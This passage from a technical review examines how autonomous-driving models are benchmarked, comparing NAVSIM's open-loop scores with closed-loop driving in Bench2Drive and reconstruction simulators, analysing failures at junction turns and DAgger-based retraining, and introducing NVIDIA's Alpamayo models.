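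*DrivingBench* had newer, commercial models steer a real Toyota, and its controls changed several times during preparation. Early versions asked for paths or curvatures, but the models were poor at judging absolute distances, so the final version asked for a steering percentage, a speed and a duration. With these controls, GPT-6 Astra finished a 127-metre course marked with cones on its second attempt, while none of the other three models got past 45%. Eight of the eleven attempts failed at the first turn, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones the lane was on, an error that simpler controls don't correct.

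### Questions about where the car has ended up

In *Bench2Drive-VL* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2026), the model picks one of eight direction keywords, such as "change lane left", and one of four speed keywords, instead of giving steering values. A conventional controller then carries out these commands.

The models also answer the questions while driving, including in situations that recordings of human driving rarely contain. A program called DriveCommenter reads the map, the traffic signals and the positions of all vehicles directly from the simulator, then works out the correct answers for the model's current situation. For instance, if the car has left the road but can still recover, the correct action is to steer back towards the centreline.

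Jia and colleagues tested three small models, each with either camera images or an overhead map, and with or without a chain in which earlier answers feed into later questions. Driving scores for the 12 combinations ranged from 9 to 59, while DriveCommenter scored 100. Eight combinations completed no routes without a violation, and the other four completed 20% of routes without one. Those percentages are consistent with as few as five routes per combination, so the scores are rough. They are also not comparable with the scores in *DriveHierarchy*, because a collision multiplies the score by 0.6 here and by 0.2 or 0.3 there. Still, easier controls clearly did not make these models reliable drivers.

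Even in the states that the models' own driving produced, some question scores did not predict driving performance well. The two combinations that scored highest at listing the important objects in a scene, at about 60, drove worst, while the one that scored lowest, at 48, drove second best. Scores for choosing the right direction and speed matched driving performance much more closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.85 across the 12 combinations. Part of that correlation is expected because those choices control the car, and the 12 combinations are not independent cases because they are variants of three models.

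The average driving score fell from 40 to 30 when the questions were chained, and Jia and colleagues conclude that chaining made driving worse. However, only three of the six pairs got worse, and one model, Gemma 3 4B, accounts for the entire net drop. With the chain, it often used irrelevant earlier answers to infer speed limits that did not exist. Its score on the speed-limit question with camera images fell from 100 to 19.

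## NAVSIM and Bench2Drive: can a score on recorded frames predict driving?

A closed-loop test of one driving model can take hours of simulation. Scoring the model's plans on recorded frames is far quicker, so developers would save a lot of time if that score reliably predicted driving. In *DriveHierarchy*, scores on written questions were an uncertain guide to driving, but a planned path is much closer to driving than a written answer is. A growing number of models have published scores on both NAVSIM, which scores planned paths on real recordings, and Bench2Drive, which scores whole drives in a simulator. Researchers can therefore check how well NAVSIM scores predict Bench2Drive scores.

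### Distance from the human path

For years the usual score was *displacement error*, the average distance between the path a model plans and the path the human driver took. If a plan is 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the human's position after one, two and three seconds, its displacement error is 1 metre. The score doesn't account for what is at those positions, so a plan that runs a metre behind the human scores the same as one that runs a metre to the side, where a cyclist might be.

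Many researchers computed displacement error on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives created mainly for testing object detection. In 2023 a small network called AD-MLP matched the best displacement errors there using only data about the car's own motion. *NAVSIM* (2024), the paper that introduced the NAVSIM benchmark, attributes this largely to the recordings. By Li and colleagues' count, the car drives straight in about 75% of nuScenes scenes, so a car that continues its current motion stays close to the human's path. A car controlled by AD-MLP could not brake for a pedestrian, because it could not detect one.

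Results on the nuPlan benchmark showed a different problem. The table gives these results, from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, with all scores out of 100.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Follows the lane centre and uses a formula to keep its distance | 38 | 76 | 77 |
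| PDM-Open | Small network that receives the lane centre and the car's own motion | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based plans and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, plus a network that adjusts the plan after the first two seconds | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner in the comparison, although it receives no information about other road users. In one closed-loop example, compounding errors took its car off the road. In the same scene, IDM took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score, but it stayed on the road.

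PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of how little the open-loop score had to do with driving. Its network adjusts only the part of each plan beyond the first two seconds, which nuPlan's controller doesn't use. These adjustments doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove.

Good prediction does not necessarily cause bad driving. The entry with the best open-loop score in the 2023 nuPlan challenge, 88, also scored 82 and 85 in the closed-loop tests. Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that nuPlan's reacting vehicles use a formula similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. But that can't explain much of its score, since IDM scored about the same with replayed traffic.

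### How NAVSIM scores a plan

NAVSIM keeps the recorded images but scores the model's planned path with a short simulation instead of by its distance from the human driver's path. The model receives one moment from a real drive: camera images, laser-scanner data, optionally the previous 1.5 seconds, the car's speed and acceleration, and a direction (left, straight or right). It outputs one path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller moves a simplified car along this path in steps of a tenth of a second, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The simulation needs only a map and vehicle outlines, so it produces no new images and the model cannot change its plan. NAVSIM is therefore still an open-loop test, although its score counts collisions and progress.

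That score is the *PDM score*, named after the Predictive Driver Model planners in the table above:

PDM score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1. The first term is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The second is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. Progress is the distance covered along the route as a share of what PDM-Closed could safely cover with perfect information. The time-to-collision term is 0 if, at any point, the car would soon collide by keeping its current speed and heading. Comfort depends on acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

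Suppose a stopped van blocks part of the lane and PDM-Closed could safely cover 30 metres in four seconds. A model plans a smooth path around the van that covers 24 metres, so its progress is 0.8 and every other term is 1. The plan scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or about 0.92. If the path runs too close to an oncoming car, the time-to-collision term falls to 0 and the score drops to 0.5. If the path mounts the pavement, the score is 0. A car that waits behind the van makes no progress but still scores (0 + 5 + 2) ÷ 12, or about 0.58.

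The benchmark averages these scores over its test scenes and usually reports the result out of 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages of the separate terms. For UniAD, a 2023 model that combines perception, prediction and planning in one network, this mistake gives 79.3 instead of the correct 83.4. This is probably because failures on different terms tend to occur in the same scenes, so multiplying the averages counts those scenes more than once.

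NAVSIM also removes the easy scenes that made nuScenes misleading. Its developers dropped every scene in which holding speed and heading would score above 0.8, along with scenes in which the human driver's own path scored below 0.8. On the roughly 12,000 remaining test scenes, holding speed and heading scores 20.6 and the human path scores 94.8. Camera input clearly matters on this test, since a network without it scores 65.6, while the camera-based models in the original paper score 83 to 84.

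NAVSIM's developers tested whether the PDM score predicts closed-loop driving by running 151 planners through 396 closed-loop scenarios in nuPlan. For all five types of planner, the PDM score agreed with the closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. But some of the agreement is to be expected, because the PDM score is a reimplementation of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The planners also received the true positions of other road users instead of images. Bench2Drive is a harder test because its simulator, roads and scoring rules are all different.

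### What version 2 adds

Version 2 of NAVSIM adds four terms to the score: driving in the right direction, obeying traffic lights, keeping to the lane and a further comfort check. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the new formula, in which direction and traffic lights multiply the score, as collisions do, while lane keeping and the new comfort check join the weighted average. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the model also loses no points for breaking a rule that the human driver broke in the same scene. If the human crossed a lane marking to pass the van, the model can cross it too without penalty.

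A larger change is that the model must plan again from follow-up positions, using synthetic images the developers generated in advance. According to *Driving on Registers* (2026), these images show the scene from shifted and rotated positions, which gives some indication of whether a model can recover from being off course. Positions near the end of the first plan count most. For example, if the first plan scores 0.9 and two follow-up plans score 0.9 (weight 0.75) and 0.4 (weight 0.25), the follow-up average is 0.775 and the final score is 0.9 × 0.775, or about 0.70. Each plan still runs to its end without correction, so small errors can't build up over a long drive.

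### How Bench2Drive scores a drive

Bench2Drive runs in CARLA, an open-source simulator that generates street scenes with computer graphics. It has 220 short routes covering 44 types of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in or an obstacle that forces a detour. The test is closed-loop, and other road users react to the car.

The *driving score* for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. If a car completes 80% of a route, hits another vehicle and runs a red light, it scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. The *success rate* is the share of routes completed without a violation. A car that finished every route but hit one vehicle on each would have a driving score of 60 and a success rate of 0.

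Published driving scores follow one of two sets of rules, so some are hard to compare. CARLA's leaderboard rules multiply the score by 0.7 each time the car drives too slowly. Bench2Drive's rules report speed separately, as "efficiency", and relax the time limit. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 65.89 under the leaderboard rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

A closed-loop score can also credit a model with driving it did not do. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes steers towards the next point on the route instead of following the model's planned path. In some scenarios this happened in more than half of all frames. When they switched this behaviour off in a test on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.42 to 19.76, while that of another model, VAD, barely changed. A simple program that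 used no camera input, held 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 48.57 on the same routes. This was within five points of two well-known models, much as AD-MLP had matched the leaders on nuScenes.

### The correlation between the two benchmarks

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gathered published results in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* to see which open-loop scores correlate with good driving. Lower displacement error is better, so a perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with the driving score. They report −0.36 for seven models, but the values in their table give −0.14, and both correlations are too weak to be useful.

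The NAVSIM score did much better. It had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score across the eight models below.

| Model | NAVSIM score | Collision avoidance | Progress | Driving score | NAVSIM rank | Driving rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 1 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 3 | 5 |
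| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 4 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 5 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 6 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 7 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 8 | 8 |

The ranks in the table give the 0.90 correlation. With no ties, a rank correlation equals 1 − 6 × S ÷ (n × (n² − 1)), where n is the number of ranked items and S is the sum of the squared differences between the two ranks. From the top of the table, the differences are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so S = 8. The correlation is 1 − 48 ÷ 504, or 0.905.

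The two correlations are not directly comparable, because they cover different models and the driving scores follow different rules. But UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt are in both sets. NAVSIM ranks them in the same order as their driving scores under either set of rules, while displacement error reverses that order. Three models are too few to prove much, but the result supports Wang and colleagues' view that NAVSIM is the better guide.

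They also correlated the separate NAVSIM terms with driving. The correlation was 0.83 for progress and only 0.45 for collision avoidance. This is weak evidence that progress matters more than safety, because the models' collision-avoidance scores range only from 97.8 to 99.5, which is too narrow to separate them well. Removing one model, SafeDrive, also raises the collision-avoidance correlation to about 0.67.

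### Why SafeDrive changed places

SafeDrive checks in detail whether possible paths would hit something or leave the road. Its paper, *SafeDrive* (2026), reports only 61 collisions in 12,146 NAVSIM test cases. SafeDrive ranks third of the eight models on NAVSIM but fifth at driving, behind two models with lower NAVSIM scores.

Wang and colleagues blame excessive caution. A cautious plan loses little on NAVSIM, where even the car that waits behind the van scores 0.58. On a longer drive, the same habit could make a car miss a green light and eventually run out of time, or never find a gap in traffic large enough to enter.

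This could well happen, but their data give the explanation little support. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two models that overtook it. Wang and colleagues also cite the penalty for driving too slowly, but they say the driving scores in this comparison follow Bench2Drive's rules, which omit that penalty. SafeDrive may still have got stuck or run out of time. A count of its time-outs and collisions on Bench2Drive would help settle this, but they don't give one.

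Other experiments suggest that a car can be too slow or too fast for a good driving score. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran eight models on all 220 routes, efficiency and driving score correlated at 0.85, since models that stall or crawl leave routes unfinished. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied the speed of a single model built on UniAD. Choosing the highest of the speeds that the model rated safe, instead of the median, raised efficiency from 176 to 253 but lowered the driving score from 74.3 to 69.5.

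### How far to trust the 0.90

The correlation is weaker among good models, which are the ones developers usually want to choose between. For the four models with the highest NAVSIM scores, each model's two ranks differ by one place, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 60 = 0.6. Randomly ordering four models would give a correlation at least that high about 21% of the time.

Correlations often fall like this when a comparison covers only a narrow range of scores, which statisticians call *restricted range*. UniAD is ten points below DriveSuprim on NAVSIM, a larger gap than most chance variation in training or testing would produce. Near the top, the scores are close enough that chance can change the order. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2 differ by only 0.4 points on NAVSIM, less than the standard deviation of 0.56 that the benchmark's developers found when they trained one of their own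 models three times. Yet the two models' driving scores are 22 points apart, much more than the variation of about 5 points that Wang and colleagues say can occur between runs.

The problem is likely to grow as scores improve. *Driving on Registers* reports that a model trained with extra synthetic data scored 94.6 on NAVSIM, just below the human score of 94.8.

Eight models are also a small sample. The method used for *DriveHierarchy* gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98 for the full correlation, so the true relationship could be moderate or nearly perfect. The four lowest scorers are in the same order on both benchmarks, but that too could easily be luck. Wang and colleagues also tried simpler formulas, and just adding the on-the-road and progress terms also gave a correlation of 0.90. Eight models are too few to show which formula predicts driving best.

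The scores come from several papers, and the models differ in their cameras, network sizes and training data. Bench2Drive has its own training set of simulated drives, so a model's two scores normally come from two separately trained networks with the same name. The correlation is therefore mostly evidence about designs, and it doesn't show that a particular network that scores well on NAVSIM will drive well.

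Errors in the closed-loop scores add to the doubt. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the controller and the route points, then measured 37.58 for UniAD on all 220 routes, compared with the published 45.81. UniAD would still rank last, and their score for SparseDriveV2, 87.17, was close to the published one. They did not test the other six models in the table.

Wang and colleagues set out to examine NAVSIM version 2, but the 0.90 is for version 1. They list version 2 scores for five models that also have driving scores, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.4. SafeDrive is again the main reason, because it has the second-highest version 2 score and the lowest driving score. Five models are far too few to show that version 2 predicts driving less well than version 1, but there is no evidence here that it predicts driving better.

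### Comparing versions of the same model

Open-loop results are more useful when the models being compared differ only in scale. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from the robotaxi company Waymo, studied a series of models from one family, trained with increasing amounts of computing. The models then drove in a simulator that mixed replayed traffic with simulated road users that could react. Closed-loop failures fell steadily as computing increased, and followed the same kind of curve as open-loop loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts recorded movements:

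failures = a × Cᵇ + K

C is the computing used in training, b is negative, and K is a level of failure that more computing does not remove. If b were −0.3, ten times as much computing would halve the failures above K.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar pattern as training data increased. The improvement in its imitation-trained models levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

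Waymo points out that studies where the two kinds of score disagreed had compared different models. Versions of one model share their inputs, training method and many of their weaknesses, so a lower open-loop loss is more likely to mean the whole system has improved. This may not hold if developers change the reward, the controller or the kind of plan the model outputs.

A team that has doubled its training data can therefore use an open-loop score to check for progress between simulator runs, as long as it occasionally confirms that closed-loop results are improving too. It can also reasonably use NAVSIM to reject a design that scores ten points below its rivals, but the difference between 91.6 and 92.0 is too small to be a good basis for choosing a design. No NAVSIM score can show that a car is safe to put on the road. The test ends after four seconds, other road users never react, and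 some models with high scores fail at ordinary junction turns when they have to drive. NAVSIM's developers strongly encourage also using a closed-loop simulator such as CARLA.

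## Turning at a junction: models that plan well and drive badly

A model trained on real camera images might do badly in CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, partly because the computer-generated streets look artificial. A *reconstruction simulator* rebuilds recorded real scenes in three dimensions and can show them from positions the recording car never occupied. A model can then drive in a closed loop through streets that look much like its training data. Tests in three of these simulators showed that leading driving models often fail to complete an ordinary 90-degree turn, a weakness that NAVSIM scores had not revealed.

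### How a recording becomes a simulator

*HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how one of the three works. The software uses a technique called *3D Gaussian splatting*. It starts with the images that a car recorded along a street and fills a three-dimensional space with millions of small translucent blobs, called Gaussians, each with its own position, size, orientation, colour and opacity. It then draws the blobs from the viewpoint of each recorded image, compares the drawing with that image and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference. Once the two match closely, it can also draw the street from a metre further left than the camera was.

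Other vehicles have their own sets of blobs, which the simulator can move separately. Each time the model acts, the simulator works out the car's new position and draws the next images from there.

Simulated images get worse as the car moves away from the recorded path. Blobs that look right from the original camera positions can be in the wrong place, so lane markings may bend when the car drifts sideways. Zhou and colleagues reduce this by forcing nearby patches of road to be flat, but HUGSIM still renders views poorly when they are far from the recording or very close to objects. Pedestrians can also blur, because the software treats moving objects as rigid. These faults are most likely to appear when the car is already off course, so testers have to check whether the simulator caused a failure.

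### HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, compare HUGSIM with two newer simulators, NVIDIA's AlpaSim and Odyssey. The table describes the versions they used.

| | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 436 scenarios from four public datasets | 433 clips from an NVIDIA dataset | 100 city routes from nuPlan recordings |
| Length of a drive | Up to 100 seconds | 20 seconds | Up to 100 seconds |
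| Other traffic | Replayed cars, cars that yield and cars that try to hit the tested car | Repeats the recording | Repeats the recording |
| When things go wrong | A collision ends the drive | A collision the car caused scores 0 | A collision does not end the drive |
| Known weakness | Inserted traffic largely decides the score | Cars behind often hit a cautious model | Route points often lie outside the lane |

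HUGSIM calculates its *HD-Score* in two steps. At each moment, the car scores 0 if it is in a collision or off the road, and otherwise scores a weighted average of time-to-collision and comfort. The simulator then averages these values over the drive and multiplies the result by the share of the route completed. A car that averages 0.9 and completes half its route scores 0.45.

*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes AlpaSim's simpler scoring rule. A drive scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from the route. Otherwise, the score is the car's progress relative to the human's, divided by 0.8 and capped at 1. A car that covers 60% of the human's distance therefore scores 0.75, and one that covers 80% or more scores 1.

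Simulators have ordinary bugs too. Gao and colleagues had to correct HUGSIM's controller, which misread the direction it was meant to follow, and AlpaSim's scoring program, which measured one distance incorrectly.

### 269 turns

*LaWanle* is a benchmark of 269 turns, with 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. In each one, the recorded human driver turned about 90 degrees left or right. The test covers the stretch from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres after it. A model fails if it causes a collision, leaves the road, doesn't take the turn, stalls, or never reaches the junction. The rule is fairly lenient, since running a red light or crossing a lane marking doesn't count as a failure. The benchmark excludes turns that another vehicle spoiled.

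The table shows the percentage of turns passed. An asterisk marks a model's home simulator, one that its developers trained it on or reported results for.

| Driver | Type | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Perception, prediction and planning in one network | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | VLA | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | Proposes 64 paths and picks one | 13 | 38 | 54* |
| WA-JEPA | Predicts the future scene, then plans | 9 | 33 | 68* |
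| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA that writes reasoning | 66* | 28 | 42 |
| garage | Outputs a path directly from images | 54* | 41 | 51 |
| Gao and colleagues' own policy | Retrained lane-keeping model | 76* | 56 | 47 |
| Replay of the human drive | Recording | 100 | 89 | 88 |

Replaying the recorded human drive is a control for the pass rule. If the replay had failed half the turns, there would be a problem with the rule or the scenes. On HUGSIM, it failed only by colliding with inserted vehicles, which a recording can't react to. On Odyssey, a corner of the car went less than 80 centimetres past the mapped edge of the road. The replay doesn't measure how well a person would drive in the simulator, and its perfect result on AlpaSim is unsurprising because each scene was built from the recorded drive.

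### The gap from NAVSIM

Gao and colleagues evaluated models' plans at the 2,406 NAVSIM test moments when the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far in the same direction, avoided collisions, stayed on the road, kept to the correct direction of travel and obeyed traffic lights. AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage succeeded at 86 to 95% of these moments. When the same four models drove in simulation, they passed 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator.

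Some of the gap arises because the car is already turning in about half of NAVSIM's turning moments, so a model can succeed by continuing its current motion. A full turn also takes many plans, which gives a model more chances to fail. But length alone doesn't explain the difference. On Odyssey, DrivoR, WA-JEPA, garage and the group's own policy completed 87 to 91% of straight stretches about as long as a turn, but 33 to 56% of turns. UniAD and AutoVLA had trouble on straight roads as well.

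The six released models caused a collision with another vehicle in only about one in ten of their failed turns. They left the road in 38 to 48% of failed turns, depending on the simulator. On HUGSIM, Alpamayo 1.5 failed most often by stalling, while WA-JEPA and DrivoR failed most often by not taking the turn.

WA-JEPA barely used its navigation command. At T-junctions, changing the command from "left" to "right" moved the end of its plan by less than one degree. DrivoR followed the command mainly at low speed. When Gao and colleagues gave it a false speed of 2 metres per second on 110 turns it had missed, it turned on 63 of them and passed 33. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025), Hydra-MDP also ignored more than 30% of the alternative commands it was given at junctions.

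### Why HUGSIM's score hid the problem

Researchers were already publishing closed-loop results on HUGSIM before LaWanle, usually as one overall score. On that score, garage and WA-JEPA are tied at 0.46, but garage passes 51% of HUGSIM's turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%.

The overall score mostly measures how a model handles inserted traffic, which appears in 81% of the scenarios. The human replay scores 0.88 in scenarios without inserted vehicles and 0.15 in those with them. Its average across all scenarios is about 0.29, well below the scores of garage and WA-JEPA. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) scores 0.30, but this doesn't mean it drives about as well as a person, because the human replay is a recording and can't react to the inserted vehicles.

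Many drives also end before the car reaches a junction. In the full scenarios, between 38 and 53% of HUGSIM's 99 turns went untested for this reason, depending on the model. When the car does reach a turn, driving it badly may barely lower the score. A car that cuts across the pavement for two seconds of a 60-second drive without hitting anything scores 0 for those two seconds, which lowers its overall score by only about 3%. Failed turns accounted for 8 to 12% of the score lost by the three models that Gao and colleagues examined.

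### Finding the moment a turn goes wrong

To find the cause, Gao and colleagues drove each HUGSIM turn from eight different starts. The first was on the recorded path, 25 metres before the junction. Six others each made one change to that start, moving the car half a metre to either side, rotating it 3 degrees in either direction, or making it 1 metre per second faster or slower. The last was 40 metres before the junction, where the scene allowed it.

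Most models had mixed results on between 23 and 41% of turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. AutoVLA had mixed results on 69%. These turns are useful because the street and the model are the same each time, so the difference in outcome must come from how the drive unfolded.

How the car approached the junction explained little about why it failed. By 10 metres before the junction, the models had corrected the changes in heading and speed, though part of the sideways offset remained. Four in five starts were heading within 2 degrees of the successful ones, and two in five of these still failed. When the researchers paired a failing start with a passing one, the failing car was further from the human's heading in 42 to 63% of pairs before the junction, close to the 50% expected by chance. Five metres into the junction, it was further from the human's heading in 82% of pairs.

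This pattern could still have been a symptom of another problem, so they next changed the heading directly. They took turns that a model normally passed, rotated the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry and let the model continue. Rotating the car towards the inside of the turn made garage fail 3 of 17 turns and the group's own policy fail 5 of 27. Rotating it towards the outside made WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Rotating each model's car the other way caused no failures. With no change, the simulator reproduced the original run exactly, so chance variation between runs can't explain these results.

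As a control, the researchers moved the car 5 centimetres sideways, which caused one failure in 176 runs. This is a much milder disturbance than pointing the car 4 degrees off course, which makes it drift about 70 centimetres over the next 10 metres unless it corrects, so the control doesn't show that position is unimportant. Both sizes are realistic, though: when the researchers made a car follow a bad plan for half a second, it was typically 3 to 6 degrees off in heading but no more than 10 centimetres out of place.

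The last experiment was an attempt to fix failed turns. Before each plan reached the controller, a program rotated it to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human's path. The typical correction was only 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey.

| Failed turns | Rescued by the correction | Rescued by the same angle in a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| garage on AlpaSim | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
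| Own policy on AlpaSim | 9 of 19 | 2 of 19 |
| Three models on Odyssey, turns taken too wide | 20 of 42 | 1 of 42 |

In total, the correction rescued 36 of 71 turns, while the random version rescued 3. This is strong evidence that many of these plans needed a small rotation in the right direction. A real car couldn't use the correction, because it has no recording of a human driving the same turn.

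### What this adds to compounding error

Some of the results fit the usual account of compounding error. In AlpaSim junctions, garage planned badly on 2 to 3% of frames when it was placed on the human's path, but on 12% when it was driving.

The models corrected most errors on straight roads. In failed turns, the first bad plan typically came when the car was within about half a metre of the human's path, and cars in successful turns were often further away than that. The weakness seems to be specific to junctions, where the model undercorrects a heading error of a few degrees and the car has little room before it reaches the kerb. The number of junctions on a route may therefore predict failure better than the length of the drive.

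Gao and colleagues also tested other explanations. Giving the turn command earlier or planning more often fixed at most a few more turns than a control did. Garage made about as many bad plans from real photographs as from simulated images, although this test used only positions on the human's path, where the simulated images are best. The team did not rule out that cars enter some turns too fast, or find out why the models correct too little.

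### The home advantage

Five of the seven models have a home simulator, and each of the five passed a larger share of turns there than on either of the other two simulators. On average, they passed 64% of turns on their home simulator and 36% on the other two.

That comparison mixes the home-simulator advantage with differences in difficulty. HUGSIM's turns start close to the junction, and UniAD and AutoVLA, which have no home simulator, also did far better there. Comparing models on the same simulator is fairer. On AlpaSim, the three home models passed 54 to 76% of turns, while the other four each passed at most 19%. The gap was much smaller on HUGSIM, where the two home models averaged 61% and the other five averaged 48%. HUGSIM's 99 turns are also at only 22 places, and only 4 of the 21 pairs of models differ reliably.

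Familiar cameras and route instructions could be enough to help a home model, even if it hasn't trained on the test scenes. DrivoR and WA-JEPA never trained on HUGSIM's scenes, though their developers may have chosen versions that scored well there. Alpamayo 1.5 trained on the dataset that supplies AlpaSim's scenes, but none of its AlpaSim turns is known to come from a training clip.

A simulator's controller also affects how well a model drives. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, their own policy, unchanged, drove 6 of 12 selected turns cleanly instead of all 12.

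A single closed-loop score is therefore weak evidence about driving in general. Of the six released models, WA-JEPA is the best at turning on HUGSIM but fifth on AlpaSim, so a developer who looked at only one simulator could reach opposite conclusions depending on which it was. A result from a simulator that no developer used would probably be more informative. Odyssey is the closest to that, and no released model passed more than 41% of its turns.

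### Training on the policy's own mistakes

Gao and colleagues then tried to train a model to turn at junctions. They started with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose model keeps a car in its lane but was not designed to turn. They added inputs for the route and the car's motion, left the vision encoder unchanged and trained only 5% of the parameters.

Their main method was *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. It works as follows:

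1. Train a first policy on recordings of human driving.
2. Let the policy drive, and save the situations it gets into.
3. Have an expert label each situation with the right action from there.
4. Add these examples to the earlier ones and train again on all of them.
5. Repeat the process with the new policy.

Suppose the car has drifted 1.2 metres outside its proper line in a turn. In *Lao Siji*, the expert is a program with access to the map and the human driver's position in the lane. It calculates a smooth path back to that line over 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds, choosing the shortest time that keeps sideways acceleration within 4 m/s². The program labelled about 273,000 situations this way, which would have been very laborious by hand. Its labels corrected only steering, and a separate set of rules handled speed. *OPTED* (2026) uses a similar approach in AlpaSim, but its teacher is a policy trained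 with reinforcement learning.

The original model passed 19% of AlpaSim turns. It passed 51% after training on recordings and 76% after the DAgger rounds, so more than half of the improvement came before DAgger. To measure DAgger's contribution more directly, the researchers repeated the final training without the situations the expert had labelled. The share of turns passed was then 9 to 15 percentage points lower on each of the three simulators. Removing the speed rules lowered the overall AlpaSim score but had no clear effect on turning.

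The policy also improved on Odyssey, from 11% to 56%, and on HUGSIM, from 3% to 47%, although it had not practised on either. The Odyssey result needs some caution because 68 of the 100 routes overlap with drives used in training. The researchers found no sign that the overlap helped, but their test could only rule out a large advantage. The policy's lead on Odyssey comes mostly from reaching more junctions. On the 46 turns that every model reached, it passed 47% and came fifth, although the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

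### Recovery data

Since small heading errors inside junctions caused so many failures, the researchers trained the model on more of them. They pushed the car off its line near junctions, labelled the way back and added these *recovery data* to the training set. The developers choose the mistakes in recovery data, unlike in DAgger, which collects mistakes that the policy makes itself.

The policy learned to recover from the pushes. It completed 23 of the 27 turns in which the researchers pushed the car, while a control trained for just as long without the new data completed 14. But it got no better at turns without a push on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its pass rate for these turns was 17 percentage points lower than the control's.

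One reason seems to be that the policy had learned to steer back towards the supplied route instead of the visible lane. When the researchers shifted the route by 1.75 metres, the policy's plan moved by 38% of that distance, compared with 17% for the control. On Odyssey, where the route often lies outside the lane at corners, the policy drove 2 of 12 selected turns cleanly, compared with 11 when it had an accurate route.

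The researchers then made the route unreliable during training so that the policy would have to rely more on its cameras. Two versions, each trained three times, passed 8 and 9 percentage points more Odyssey turns than the policies they started from. However, a control trained for equally long with no new data gained 5 points, and the new data brought no reliable improvement over that control on any simulator. The control covered only one of the three training runs, so a small benefit remains possible.

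## Alpamayo: training a model to reason and drive

Alpamayo 1.5, one of the models in the turning tests, belongs to a family of VLAs from NVIDIA that write a short reason before they plan a path.

The Alpamayo family began in 2025 with Alpamayo-R1, which NVIDIA tested in sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Version 1.5 has 10 billion parameters. NVIDIA (2026) announced Alpamayo 2 Super in June 2026. Its language model has 32 billion parameters and its action expert has 2 billion, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026). NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) describes the models available in August 2026 as teacher models that run in data centres, not in cars.

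Alpamayo 2 Edge followed in November. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes it as small enough to run on a car's computer. The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 (Leiphone) reports in *英伟达博客发声* (2026) that the language model has about 2.45 billion parameters and the action expert about 0.2 billion. In December NVIDIA (2026) extended Alpamayo to robot navigation.

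### From a trace to a path

As in the van example, all of these driving models have a vision-language backbone that writes the trace and an action expert that produces the path. The action expert is a diffusion decoder, a network that refines random numbers step by step.

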